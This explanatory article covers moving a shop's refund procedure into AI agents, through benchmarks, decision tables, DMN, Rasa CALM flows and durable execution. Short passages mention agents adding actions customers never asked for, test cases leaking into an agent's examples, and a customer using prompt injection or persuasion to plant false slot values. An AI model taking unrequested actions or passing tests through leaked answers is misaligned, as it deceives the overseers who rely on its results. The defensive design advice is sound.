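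Longer procedures weren't always harder in SOP-Bench. A fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points had an average success rate of 84%, while a video-labelling procedure with 8 steps and 2 decision points averaged 28%. The video task gave agents 26 tools, 20 of them decoys. Removing the decoys raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 21% to 37%. Newer models weren't always better. In one agent design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 69%, while in the other both scored about 68%. A shop should therefore rerun its tests whenever it changes model, even for an upgrade.

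In τ-bench (June 2024), a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a run in the original version passes if the final database matches the answer key and the agent's replies contain the required facts. τ²-bench added telecom support, where the customer also has tools and the agent must explain how to use them. The latest version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (March 2026), added voice conversations and τ-Banking and made corrections to the older tasks.

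In τ-Banking, the agent has to find the relevant procedures among the company's documents before it can follow them. A task draws on about 19 documents and takes 9 to 10 tool calls on average. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of attempts, and only about 40% even with the right documents supplied, so finding them was only part of the problem. One common failure was carrying out the right actions and then adding others the customer hadn't asked for. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

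The voice tests matter for a shop that takes refund requests by phone. Text agents with reasoning completed about 85% of tasks, while the voice agents that Sierra tested completed 26% to 38% in tests with background noise, accents and interruptions. Many of the voice runs failed at the identity check because the agent misheard a name or an email address.

### Faulty tests

A model that plays the customer can also make mistakes. In JourneyBench, the simulated customer sometimes invented information or ended the conversation early. Ending early can lower a good agent's score, and an invented order number can lead the agent to the wrong branch of the procedure. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. A shop can reduce the problem by replaying real customers' messages and having staff play some of the customers. If it discards runs because the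 simulator broke its script, it should write the rule for discarding them beforehand and apply it to passes as well as failures.

Answer keys can be wrong too. A Princeton University page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, states that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. An agent that completed every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 52%. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (October 2026) reports that the benchmark still contains some that nobody can solve or that have no single right answer. It also criticises τ-bench's method of combining scores, which overestimates some models.

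Some of these problems come from the procedure, not the test. If two experienced clerks disagree about whether "they're not very loud" describes a fault, a test case that depends on the answer can't measure the agent until the shop decides. JourneyBench had five contact-centre workers review ten procedures written by a model, and kept only the four that all five approved on every point.

Test cases can also leak into the agent. In December 2025, one agent's results were removed from the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* because the agent's worked examples included test cases. The same thing can happen at a shop if somebody tries to fix a failed test by pasting the conversation into the agent's instructions. The agent may then pass that case without improving on similar ones, so the shop should keep some cases that nobody uses during development.

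The leading models are hard to tell apart on the older τ-bench domains because their scores are all high, and faulty tasks may cause some of the remaining failures. These scores also provide much less evidence than a refund desk needs. Even if an agent passed all 50 airline tasks, that would only be evidence that it fails less than about 6% of the time, and only with customers who want to change their flights.

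## Choosing which decisions to move into code, and writing them down exactly

If tests show that the refund agent sometimes skips the manager's approval, the shop can reword the instructions, add a check that blocks unapproved refunds, or have a program request the approval every time. These fixes leave the model with different amounts of control. In *AI Agent or Deterministic Workflow*, Kovalenko (2026) built one support-ticket system in four ways and compared them by what decides the next step. All four give the same answer in a demonstration, but they differ in cost, response time and how hard it is to explain a decision afterwards.

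### Five designs

The simplest design puts the company's procedure in the prompt as written. A team can also restructure it first, for example as a checklist or a table. In *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025), the model receives a table of rules, extracts the relevant facts from a text, finds the matching row and returns that row's message. Because the model does every step itself, it can still pick the wrong row.

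The other designs add code. A tracker stores the agent's position in the procedure and gives the agent the next required step. A guard checks actions that change state. In a flow, code runs the whole procedure. A company can combine these designs, for instance by putting guards on the actions in a flow.

| Design | What picks the next step | What can still go wrong | Running cost | Building cost |
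|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | The model | Every kind of departure from the procedure | The model processes the whole document on every turn | Lowest |
| Procedure restructured in the prompt | The model | The same departures, perhaps less often | About the same | Some rewriting and testing |
| Tracker beside the agent | The model, with directions from code | The model ignores the directions, or the tracker has the wrong position | Shorter instructions, plus the tracker's updates | Somebody must define each step and how to tell that it is done |
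| Guards on actions | The model, but code can block an action | Wrong refusals, missing steps that no guard covers, false facts passed to a guard | Very little, apart from retries after a block | One rule for each protected action |
| Flow that code runs | Code | Misread customers, mistakes in the flow, requests it doesn't cover | Short model calls, though sometimes more of them | Highest |

Moving rules from the prompt into code can make decisions considerably more accurate. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes 62 rules for deciding appeals, including disputes over packaging damage, that a model had derived from records of experts' decisions. With the rules in the prompt, five models chose the right action 69.2% of the time on average, no better than the 70.3% without any rules. As Python code, the same rules scored between 76.8% and 79.6% on three production benchmarks, without calling a model.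 The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since only the first averages over five models. The code still got more than a fifth of its decisions wrong, because translating incomplete rules into code doesn't fill in what they leave out.

For short procedures, the gain from moving decisions into code may be too small to notice. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) tested invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions, with the rules either in a model's prompt or in a rule engine that called the model (the hybrid). In interviews of up to 48 questions, a reasoning model working alone decided at least 58 of 60 correctly. Its score fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, and 45 of those 50 errors were unsafe. The hybrid made no mistakes in 770 runs. But on an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents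 per case, against 0.72 for the hybrid.

A ten-step refund is much shorter than a 64-question interview, so a shop with a strong model might see no difference in a small trial. But two errors in 60 runs is a failure rate of about 3%, and even 60 runs without an error would only rule out a rate of 5% or more. Also, most of these measurements come from one model family.

### Tests for each decision

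Code can make a decision only if somebody can state the condition in terms of typed data, meaning values of a fixed kind such as a date, an amount or an entry from a short list. "Over 30 days old" qualifies, but "within a reasonable time" doesn't until somebody defines it. Many office rules qualify. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes 290 rules extracted from the handbook of the software company GitLab. Each rule has conditions on typed fields, a named chain of approvers and a quotation from the handbook. A deterministic engine can run any subset of the rules.

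Moving such a decision into code is worth the effort if an error is costly or hard to undo, if the company may have to prove later that it followed the rule, or if the same decision comes up often. The $200 limit meets all three conditions. A rule can stay in the prompt if it applies to two customers a year and mistakes in applying it are harmless.

The model should keep decisions that depend on open-ended language or images, as long as a mistake is easy to correct or a later check will catch it. A person should decide when the policy allows discretion, when nobody has seen a similar case before, or when somebody has to answer for the result. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that reliably extracted the rules an expert considered critical. Some rules needed business judgement or information from other systems, so staff still had to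 review each application in full.

Many steps contain both kinds of decision, and the designer has to separate them. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* gives the example of a customer who calls a recent purchase "the leather bag". The model should return only the order number, and code should look up the date and other details. At the refund desk, this prevents the model from changing $240 to $140.

| Step | Code | Model | Person |
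|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | Checks the login or a one-time code | Asks for it | |
| 2. Find the order | Lists the customer's orders and loads the chosen record | Matches the customer's words to an order number | |
| 3. Check the owner | Compares the accounts | Explains a refusal | |
| 4. Check age and fault | Compares the dates and applies the rule | Classifies the complaint as fault, no fault or unclear | Settles cases that stay unclear |
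| 5. Obtain a photo | Stops the case until a photo arrives | Judges whether it shows a fault | Examines photos that don't seem to |
| 6. Obtain approval | Compares the amount, sends the request and stores the reply | | The manager decides |
| 7. Choose the method | Reads how the customer paid | | |
| 8. Obtain consent | Inserts the exact amount and method into the message | Interprets the reply | |
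| 9. Issue the refund | Issues it once | | |
| 10. Send a receipt and log the case | Fills in both from stored facts | | |

The shop can further reduce the model's work by changing how it asks customers for information. An "Accept" button at step 8 records consent as typed data. A menu at step 4 would do the same for the reason for the return, although some customers would pick the wrong reason and the menu wouldn't help callers.

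### A decision table for steps 4 to 7

Before anyone can code step 4, the shop has to define "30 days old". The count could start when the customer paid or when the parcel arrived, and it could end when the customer first sent a message or when the photo arrived. Suppose the shop counts from the order date to the first message, so that a customer doesn't lose the refund because the photo arrived late.

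A decision table then sets out the rules. Its columns are inputs and results, each row is a rule, and a row matches when all its conditions hold. Programmers have used these tables since the 1960s, as Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, note. Here is a literal copy of steps 4 to 7, where a dash means any value:

| Row | Age in days | Faulty | Amount | Paid by | Result |
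|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 30 | no | – | – | Refuse |
| B | – | yes | – | – | Obtain a photo |
| C | – | – | over $200 | – | Obtain approval |
| D | – | – | – | gift card | Refund as store credit |
| E | – | – | – | card | Refund to the card |

Suppose the owner of the 41-day-old, $240 headphones just dislikes the colour. Rows A, C and D all match, which means refusing the refund, asking the manager to approve it and paying it as store credit. The numbered list avoids this overlap because step 4 comes first and a refusal ends the case, but the table doesn't record that order. Someone who knows the policy has to say whether a manager may approve a late return. Suppose they say no.

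The table also has a gap. A customer with 41-day-old, $45 headphones, paid for by card, might write "they're not very loud". If the model classifies the complaint as unclear, only row E matches, not A or B, so the program refunds the money without asking for a photo. The refunds manager decides that the agent should ask what is wrong, and that staff should take over if the answer doesn't settle it.

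The revised table has a separate column for each requirement, so that every case matches exactly one row:

| Row | Age in days | Faulty | Amount | Decision | Photo | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 30 | no | – | Refuse | – | – |
| 2 | 30 or less | no | $200 or less | Continue | no | no |
| 3 | 30 or less | no | over $200 | Continue | no | yes |
| 4 | – | yes | $200 or less | Continue | yes | no |
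| 5 | – | yes | over $200 | Continue | yes | yes |
| 6 | – | unclear | – | Ask what is wrong | – | – |

The crackling headphones match row 5. The payment method doesn't affect any of these results, so the shop puts rows D and E in a separate small table. Somebody then notices that an order paid partly by gift card and partly by card fits neither row, and the manager decides to refund each part the way the customer paid it.

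A program can find gaps and overlaps without running any cases. Let $x$ be any allowed combination of inputs, and let $M_i(x)$ mean that row $i$ matches it. A table is complete if

$$\forall x\ \exists i:\ M_i(x)$$

and no two rows overlap if

$$\forall x,\ \forall i \neq j:\ \neg\bigl(M_i(x) \wedge M_j(x)\bigr)$$

Calvanese and colleagues treat each row as a box in a space with one dimension per column. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in every dimension. Rows A and C overlap, but rows 2 and 3 don't because their amount ranges are separate. Any part of the space outside all the boxes is a gap. If rows 2 and 3 had contained "under 30", the program would have reported that an order exactly 30 days old and not faulty matches no row.

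These checks cover only the inputs that have a column in the table. The revised table passes both, but it still has no rule for a photo in which nothing looks wrong, because no column records the result of examining the photo.

### The DMN standard

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard for writing such tables, maintained by the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium. According to OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026), the first formal version appeared in September 2015 and version 1.6 in September 2026. DMN combines diagrams of how decisions depend on each other with a language precise enough for software to execute. Companies can exchange the models as XML files, so they can keep their tables when they change software suppliers.

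Every DMN table has a hit policy, which determines the result when several rows match. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* defines the main ones. Under Unique, only one row may match. Under Any, several rows may match if they give the same output. Under First, the topmost matching row supplies the result. Camunda's *DMN Hit Policy*, the manual for a widely used DMN engine, lists Unique as the default.

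The First policy allows shorter tables but is risky in a conversation, where facts arrive one at a time. In the OMG issue *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, Wijngaard points out that a lower row can produce a result before the inputs for a higher row are known. Suppose the top row is "faulty: continue" and the next is "over 30 days: refuse". The order lookup supplies the age immediately, so if the program consults the table before the customer mentions the crackle, it refuses the refund. Models make the same mistake when they answer too early, but this program would make it every time it consulted the table too early. The revised table avoids the problem because row 1 requires an explicit "no" in the fault column.

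### Drafting the rules with a model

A model can draft much of the decision logic, but its drafts need checking. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 draft DMN models from Dutch environmental law and compared them with 95 official models that run a government permit website and average 66 rules each. The drafts gave the same answers as the official models in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Giving GPT-5.1 the inputs and permitted outputs in advance made the drafts' structure 37% to 54% more similar to the official one, although similar structure didn't guarantee the same answers. Graus had switched off the model's reasoning, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a team can likewise fix the columns and their allowed values before a model fills in the rows.

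Handschuh and colleagues describe a drafting process in which a program tests each draft against hidden cases and a person decides whether to adopt it. They tried it on the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." All five runs produced a rule that passed six hidden cases, though two of the runs needed one correction each. Writing a rule for that sentence is much easier than writing rules for environmental law. A draft can also pass every case and still be wrong in situations the cases don't cover.

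According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous wording is a common cause of such errors. For example, step 6 applies if "the amount" is above $200. If a customer returns one $50 item from a $240 order, "the amount" could mean the refund or the whole order. A model asked for a finished table may choose one reading without mentioning the other, so the reviewer should compare each row with the sentence it came from. Programs are better suited to finding structural faults. Handschuh and colleagues planted such faults in a test, and ordinary program checks found all of them, while models reviewing 64 rules noticed an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts.

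The reviewer doesn't have to be a programmer. In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Porcelli (2026) recommends DMN partly because business leaders can own the decision logic while engineers maintain the system around it.

### Changing the rules

Suppose the shop lowers the approval limit from $200 to $150. If the procedure is in a prompt, somebody edits one sentence, and the shop needs new test runs to find out whether the model follows the new limit and whether anything else in its behavior has changed. If the rule is in a table, somebody edits four cells, and a program compares the old and new results for every possible input. The results should differ only for amounts above $150 and up to $200. Any other difference is a mistake in the edit. The model still answers the same questions, so its earlier test results still apply.

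Some cases will already be under way when a rule changes. A customer might report a fault in a $180 item on February 28 and send the photo on March 2. The shop could finish the case under the old limit, apply the new limit from the next step, or go by the purchase date. The right choice depends on the rule. If the shop cut the return period from 30 days to 14, customers who had already bought items could reasonably expect to keep the 30 days. A new fraud check might have to cover open cases immediately. Whoever approves a change should specify when it starts and how it affects open cases, and the program should store the rule version with each case.

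Adding a step can cause a less obvious error. If the shop adds a serial number check before the photo, a case already waiting for the manager will never get that check, so somebody has to decide which open cases should go back. If a change alters the amount or the payment method after the customer has agreed, step 8 has to run again. If an agent works from a prompt, its context may also still contain a promise it made under the old rule.

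### Whether better models remove the need

In December 2024, Anthropic published a guide that distinguished workflows from agents and advised adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. The argument over how much code an agent needs has continued since. Anthropic later added a note to the guide saying that much of the tooling it described had changed. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, counted at least five YouTube channels that misreported this in late November 2026 as Anthropic telling developers to stop building agents.

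Some people expect better models to make much of the surrounding code obsolete. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that this code contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and recommends that developers keep asking what they can stop doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so engineers added code that cleared the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, which made the code unnecessary. Letting Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results raised its score on a web-browsing test from 45.3% to 61.6%. The MD5 study's conclusion also supports this view.

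Advocates of this view also object that a flow handles only what its designers anticipated. For example, a customer might want to return one of a pair of items, or write on behalf of a relative who has died. An agent can at least attempt a sensible response, while a flow may repeat its question about the order number.

The other side argues that when a company already knows a rule exactly, it shouldn't rely on a model to follow it. Rasa advises using models to understand customers and putting business logic in flows. In *Is AI Doing Less & Less?*, Tunguz (2026) describes an agent that at first sent every task to a model and proceeded confidently but not always accurately. Six months later, 65% of the steps in 14 workflows ran as ordinary code. Tunguz is an investor describing a personal system, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic and Rasa also have commercial interests in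 this debate, since Anthropic sells models and Rasa sells software for building flows.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans imply. Anthropic also recommends dedicated tools with typed inputs for actions that need a security boundary, and suggests asking a user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code its agents write. Limiting what a token can do instead would rely on Claude not finding a way to misuse it, which becomes less safe to assume as Claude improves.

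Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating two kinds of code alike. Some code compensates for a model's weaknesses, such as a reminder of the current step on every turn. Whenever the shop changes models, it should test its agent without that code and remove the code if the results stay the same. The $200 limit exists because shops want a second person to agree before a large sum leaves the business, so even experienced human clerks need a manager's approval. A better model would skip the approval less often, but the shop would still need a record that the manager had agreed.

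Flows handle unforeseen requests poorly, but the shop can deal with such requests and still keep control of its money. When a request doesn't fit the flow, the program can pass the conversation to an agent or a member of staff. An agent helping the bereaved relative, for example, can work out what the person needs and find the order, while a guard still blocks any refund above $200 until the manager approves it.

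## Letting code run the procedure while the model handles language

Of the five designs, a flow leaves the least to the model, which mainly turns the customer's words into data that code can use. A well-documented example is CALM (Conversational AI with Language Models), which runs the assistants that Rasa sells. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and Rasa has since added to it.

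### From messages to commands

Older chatbots sorted every message into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as `block_card` or `replace_card`. Bocklisch and colleagues describe several problems with this. Someone who writes "I lost my wallet" might want to block a card or replace it, a list of hundreds of intents is hard to manage, and the program ignores what the customer said earlier.

In CALM, a language model reads the conversation so far, along with descriptions of the available flows and their slots. It then writes a short list of commands, usually one to three. The 2024 paper defines seven:

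| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `StartFlow` | Opens a flow |
| `SetSlot` | Stores or corrects a piece of information |
| `CancelFlow` | Abandons the current flow |
| `Clarify` | Asks which of several flows the customer wants |
| `KnowledgeAnswer` | Answers a question from the company's documents |
| `ChitChat` | Replies to small talk |
| `HumanHandoff` | Passes the conversation to a person |

Because the model sees the whole conversation, it can interpret very short replies. If the assistant asks whether a customer is travelling in economy class and the customer answers "sadly", the model writes `SetSlot(economy_class, true)`. Replying "cancel" normally abandons a task, but if the assistant has just asked whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel a card, the same reply opens the flow for cancelling cards.

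Code then checks the commands, updates the slots and runs the current flow until the flow needs more input from the customer. No command issues a refund or jumps to a later step. A model error can open the wrong flow or store a wrong fact, but it can't trigger a payment unless the flow reaches the payment step.

The open flows form a stack, with the most recent one on top. Code always runs the top flow. When that flow ends, code removes it and resumes the one underneath at the step where it stopped.

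### The refund procedure as a flow

Here is the refund procedure in a simplified version of Rasa's format. A `collect` step asks the customer for a slot's value and waits for the answer, and an `action` step runs ordinary code. The comments name the slots that each action fills.

```yaml
refund:
  description: refund an item the customer has bought
  steps:
    - call: identify_customer
    - collect: order_id
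    - action: load_order          # owner_ok, age_days, amount, method
      next:
        - if: not owner_ok
          then: refuse
        - else: ask_fault
    - id: ask_fault
      collect: fault              # yes, no or unclear
      next:
        - if: fault is "unclear"
          then: hand_over
        - if: fault is "no" and age_days > 30
          then: refuse
        - if: fault is "yes"
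          then: ask_photo
        - else: check_amount
    - id: ask_photo
      collect: photo
    - action: examine_photo       # photo_ok
      next:
        - if: not photo_ok
          then: hand_over
        - else: check_amount
    - id: check_amount
      next:
        - if: amount > 200
          then: get_approval
        - else: ask_consent
    - id: get_approval
      action: request_approval    # approved
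      next:
        - if: not approved
          then: refuse
        - else: ask_consent
    - id: ask_consent
      collect: consent
      ask_before_filling: true
      next:
        - if: consent
          then: pay
        - else: END
    - id: pay
      action: issue_refund
    - action: send_receipt_and_log
      next: END
    - id: refuse
      action: explain_refusal
      next: END
    - id: hand_over
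      link: human_handoff
```

According to Rasa's *Flow Steps*, a `collect` step skips its question if its slot is already full, so the assistant won't ask about faults if the customer's first message reported one. For consent, the `ask_before_filling` setting makes the code empty the slot and ask anyway. If a customer opens with "I'd like my $240 back as store credit, please" and the model stores that as consent, the flow will still ask for consent when it reaches that step.

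The shop should write a description for the `fault` slot, instructing the model to leave it empty until the customer has described the problem and to use "unclear" only if the customer's answer doesn't identify the fault.

The flow has no branches for customers who change their minds or ask about something else. CALM handles these cases with repair patterns, general-purpose flows that Rasa supplies. Rasa's *Designing the Logic Behind Conversations* points out that designers no longer have to map every path a conversation could take.

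### One conversation, turn by turn

Suppose the owner of the crackling headphones has logged in but mistypes the order number. The table shows the state after each turn, once code has run as far as it can.

| Turn | From the customer | Commands | Refund slots | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "My headphones crackle. I want a refund for order A137." | `StartFlow(refund)`, `SetSlot(order_id, A137)`, `SetSlot(fault, yes)` | A137; 12 days; $15; card; faulty | refund, waiting for a photo |
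| 2 | "Sorry, I meant A173." | `SetSlot(order_id, A173)` | A173; 41 days; $240; gift card; faulty | refund, waiting for a photo |
| 3 | A photo | None | As before, plus photo accepted and manager approved | refund, waiting for consent |
| 4 | "Before I decide, where's my other parcel?" | `StartFlow(track_parcel)` | Unchanged | track_parcel, waiting for a parcel; refund, waiting for consent |
| 5 | "The kettle." | `SetSlot(parcel_id, B204)` | Unchanged | refund, waiting for consent |
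| 6 | "OK, store credit is fine." | `SetSlot(consent, true)` | Cleared when the flow ends | Empty |

A137 is a real order by the same customer, for a $15 phone case, so it passes every check in turn 1. The assistant asks for a photo of the fault in the phone case, and the customer notices the mistake because the question names the item.

In turn 2, CALM's correction pattern replaces the order number and confirms the change to the customer. The shop's code must also load the new order and discard everything it took from the old one. If it kept the $15 from the old order, the flow would skip the manager's approval for a $240 refund.

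The flow keeps `fault: yes`, which is right here because the customer was talking about the headphones all along. But if a customer switched from a broken phone case to headphones in the wrong colour, the flow would wrongly record the headphones as faulty. A cautious shop would clear that slot too and ask again.

The photo arrives through an upload button, which fills the slot directly. A model that can read images examines the photo, code finds that $240 is above the limit, and the manager approves an hour later. The assistant then asks whether the customer accepts $240 in store credit.

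The customer asks about another parcel instead of answering the refund flow's request for consent. Two parcels are on their way, so the tracking flow prompts the customer to say which one they mean. Once the tracking flow has answered and ended, the refund flow resumes and requests consent again.

### Errors where language becomes data

In this conversation, the model has to interpret five messages and a photo. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all six right about 94% of the time, compared with the 90% for ten steps at the same accuracy. The customer can also correct some mistakes before any money moves.

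Typed values catch some errors. If the shop allows only the customer's own orders as values for `order_id`, an invented number fails at once. But A137 would pass, because it is one of the customer's orders. The prompt for GPT-5.2 in Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* tells the model not to validate values and leaves that to the system. A `collect` step can reject a bad value and ask again, but the step's validation rule can refer only to the slot being filled. To compare the order's owner with the customer, the shop needs a separate action, such as `load_order`.

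Confirmation is the main remedy for a wrong value that passes every check. The consent question should name the item as well as the amount and method. By default, Rasa applies corrections without asking for confirmation, but its guide to conversation repair explains how to require it.

Yes-or-no slots create a different problem, because Rasa's prompts instruct the model to turn positive replies into "true" and negative ones into "false". A reply such as "Fine, but why can't it go on my card?" could easily become "true", and the refund would go out before the customer got an answer. If the shop adds "unclear" as a third value, the flow can answer the question and ask for consent again.

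A model can also miss a change of subject. Suppose the assistant asks for consent and the customer writes, "Actually, could I swap them for the blue ones?" If the model treats this as a refusal, the refund flow ends and the customer gets neither a refund nor an exchange. In turn 5, the model might store the kettle's order number in `order_id`, which would switch the refund to the kettle. Rasa warns that slots with overlapping meanings can confuse the model when one flow calls another, and the same could happen here.

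The opposite error is detecting a new request where none exists. For example, a feedback comment that mentions refunds could start the refund flow. Rasa's `force_slot_filling` setting prevents this by ignoring every command except the answer to the current question. It suits a feedback form, but at the consent step it would also ignore the customer's question about the parcel.

When a request fits no flow, the model may pick the nearest one. Rasa's prompts include a warning against this. In a large assistant, the system first narrows hundreds of flows to a short list of likely ones for the model, and that list may omit the right flow. In tests by Bocklisch and colleagues, a list of 20 always included the correct flow.

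For requests that no flow covers, the shop should change two of Rasa's defaults. The standard handover pattern only sends the customer a message that the assistant can't help, so the shop must write the code that brings in a member of staff. The clarification pattern can repeat without limit, so the shop can count the attempts and pass the customer to a person after two or three.

CALM can also introduce errors into its standard messages, because an optional component has a model rephrase them to fit the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not keep the exact meaning. The shop should turn off rephrasing for the message that states the refund amount and method.

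Bocklisch and colleagues also argue that the design makes it impossible for a malicious customer to override the business logic through prompt injection. This is true of the order of the steps, because no command can change it. A customer can still lie about a fault or persuade the model to store a false value, so only the manager's approval system should be able to fill `approved`.

A shop can measure these errors separately from mistakes in the flow. Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding Tests*, a feature still in beta, compare the commands the model produces with the ones a tester expected. If the commands are right and the outcome is wrong, the fault is in the flow or its actions.

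### Continuing after a crash

The manager in turn 3 took an hour to reply, but some managers take a weekend, and the server may restart in the meantime. If the case existed only in the server's memory, the customer would have to start again. Durable execution is a way of running programs that avoids this. An engine such as Temporal saves an event history, which is a permanent record of each completed step and its result. For the headphones, it might contain:

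1. Order A173 loaded: 41 days, $240, gift card
2. Complaint classified: faulty
3. Photo received
4. Photo examined: fault visible
5. Approval requested

After a crash, the engine runs the workflow code again from the beginning. Whenever the code reaches a step already in the history, the engine supplies the saved result instead of repeating the step. This rebuilds the code's variables up to the point where it stopped, and the code then waits for the manager as before.

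Replay works only if the code makes the same choices when it receives the same results. The code therefore can't call a model, read the clock or draw a random number directly. Each of those has to be a step whose result the engine saves.

Suppose the engine called the model again for the second entry, and this time the model answered "not faulty". The code would then refuse the refund because the order is 41 days old, although the customer has already sent a photo. An engine that compares the new path with the history would stop with an error, but without that comparison the customer would get a refusal. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't reliably prevent the model from changing its answer.

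Payments need extra protection because if the server crashes after the refund goes out but before the engine saves the result, the engine will try the refund again. The shop should attach a unique key to each refund, such as the case number, so that the payment system can detect the second request and return the original result instead of paying twice.

Some workflows don't need a model while they run. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a system in which a model explores the available tools, makes trial calls and writes the workflow as a file. An engine can then run the file repeatedly without calling the model. This would suit a nightly report on refunds, but not a refund desk, where each customer writes a different message.

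### Tests of CALM

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with the older intent-based design. In 71 test conversations averaging about eight turns, the CALM assistant passed 68 and the intent-based assistant passed 34. They did about equally well in the largest group of tests, where the CALM assistant passed all 24 and the intent-based assistant passed 22. In the other groups, the CALM assistant passed 44 of 47 and the intent-based assistant passed 12.

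The developers used these tests as a guide while building both assistants, so the scores don't predict performance on new conversations. They do suggest that CALM handles more kinds of customer behaviour for a similar amount of work (1,169 lines of code and data, compared with 1,713 for the older design). The tests vary what customers do, but not how they word their messages. They also leave out an agent with the procedure in its prompt, which is the alternative most companies would now consider.

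Rasa made a comparison closer to that one in *Cut AI Assistant Costs by 77.8% with Business Logic-Enhanced LLMs* (2024). It took a travel assistant from a tutorial for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and rebuilt it in CALM, using GPT-4 for both versions. The CALM version cost $0.04 per customer message and took about 2 seconds, while the LangGraph version cost $0.10 and took 7.4 seconds. When customers changed their minds, the CALM version still cost $0.04, but the LangGraph version cost $0.18.

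Rasa also generated five conversations with the LangGraph assistant and found only one without problems. In one of the others, the assistant offered a hotel stay from April 22 to April 20. Five conversations are too few to measure reliability, since one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The comparison is also limited because Rasa sells CALM, the tutorial's code was written to teach programmers, and GPT-4 is long out of date. The cost difference is easier to believe, because generating a few short commands takes less computation than making a series of tool calls, but a shop should measure it again with current models.

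### Programs that call a model

Other researchers have tried the same split on tasks without a customer. *StateFlow* (2024) divides a task into states, with rules for moving between them and a sequence of actions in each. People had to design the states and write the prompts, though the paper suggested that models might eventually do this.

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the whole procedure as a program that calls a model at fixed points. They tested this on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks. A plan must meet the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and follow commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4, the program produced acceptable plans 35.56% of the time, compared with 18% for ATLAS, a team of cooperating agents.

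The gain came from the rules the researchers had coded. The program followed all the commonsense rules in 54% of plans, against 31% for ATLAS. It had fewer checks on the user's explicit requirements, and it met all those requirements in 39% of plans, against 42% for ATLAS.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the program outscored the other systems only because it contained more rules. They put the same rules into those systems' prompts and ran 100 tasks. The best of them scored 24.5 and the program scored 37.2, which suggests that enforcing a rule in code improves results more than stating it in a prompt.

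The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but if 54% of the plans followed all those rules, more than 450 must have broken at least one. The 35.56% figure also can't be the average of three runs on 1,000 tasks, which is what the paper describes. It matches 64 out of 180, and TravelPlanner has a separate validation set of 180 tasks, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same tasks.

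The paper's account of Alibaba's operations is more relevant to a business procedure. One program investigates servers that have run out of memory. Taking a snapshot of a server's memory briefly freezes the server, so the program blocks snapshots while the server is still handling customers. Staff had made that mistake about six times a quarter, and the mistakes stopped after the program introduced this check. The time from an alert to a draft report fell from about 30 minutes to 5. The program calls the model twice per incident, and a person reviews every draft. These before-and-after figures come from the company itself, without a control group.

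Writing such programs took fairly little effort. The memory program has 332 lines, and one for requesting leave has 87. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion. Some of the others took longer because the business rules contradicted each other, and somebody had to resolve the contradictions with the rules' owner first.

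The approach helps less when nobody can write the procedure in advance. In a test with simulated science experiments, both the program and an ordinary agent failed at tasks that required discovery along the way, such as growing plants.

### A million steps, one call at a time

The million-move Towers of Hanoi run separated the steps most completely. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. Their system, MAKER, used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and accepted a move only when it led every alternative by three votes. Each call gave the model the rules, a winning strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

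Longer tasks need a larger lead, but it grows slowly. If each call is right with probability $p$, the lead needed to complete $s$ steps with probability $t$ is

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

If a model's answer at each step is right 99% of the time, the winning answer needs a lead of two votes to give at least a 95% chance of finishing 50 steps without error, and a lead of four votes for a million steps.

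The formula assumes that errors are independent, and some weren't. A few positions confused the model repeatedly, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced this problem by discarding any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Very long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. A refund flow could likewise reject a malformed command and call the model again, instead of guessing what the command meant.

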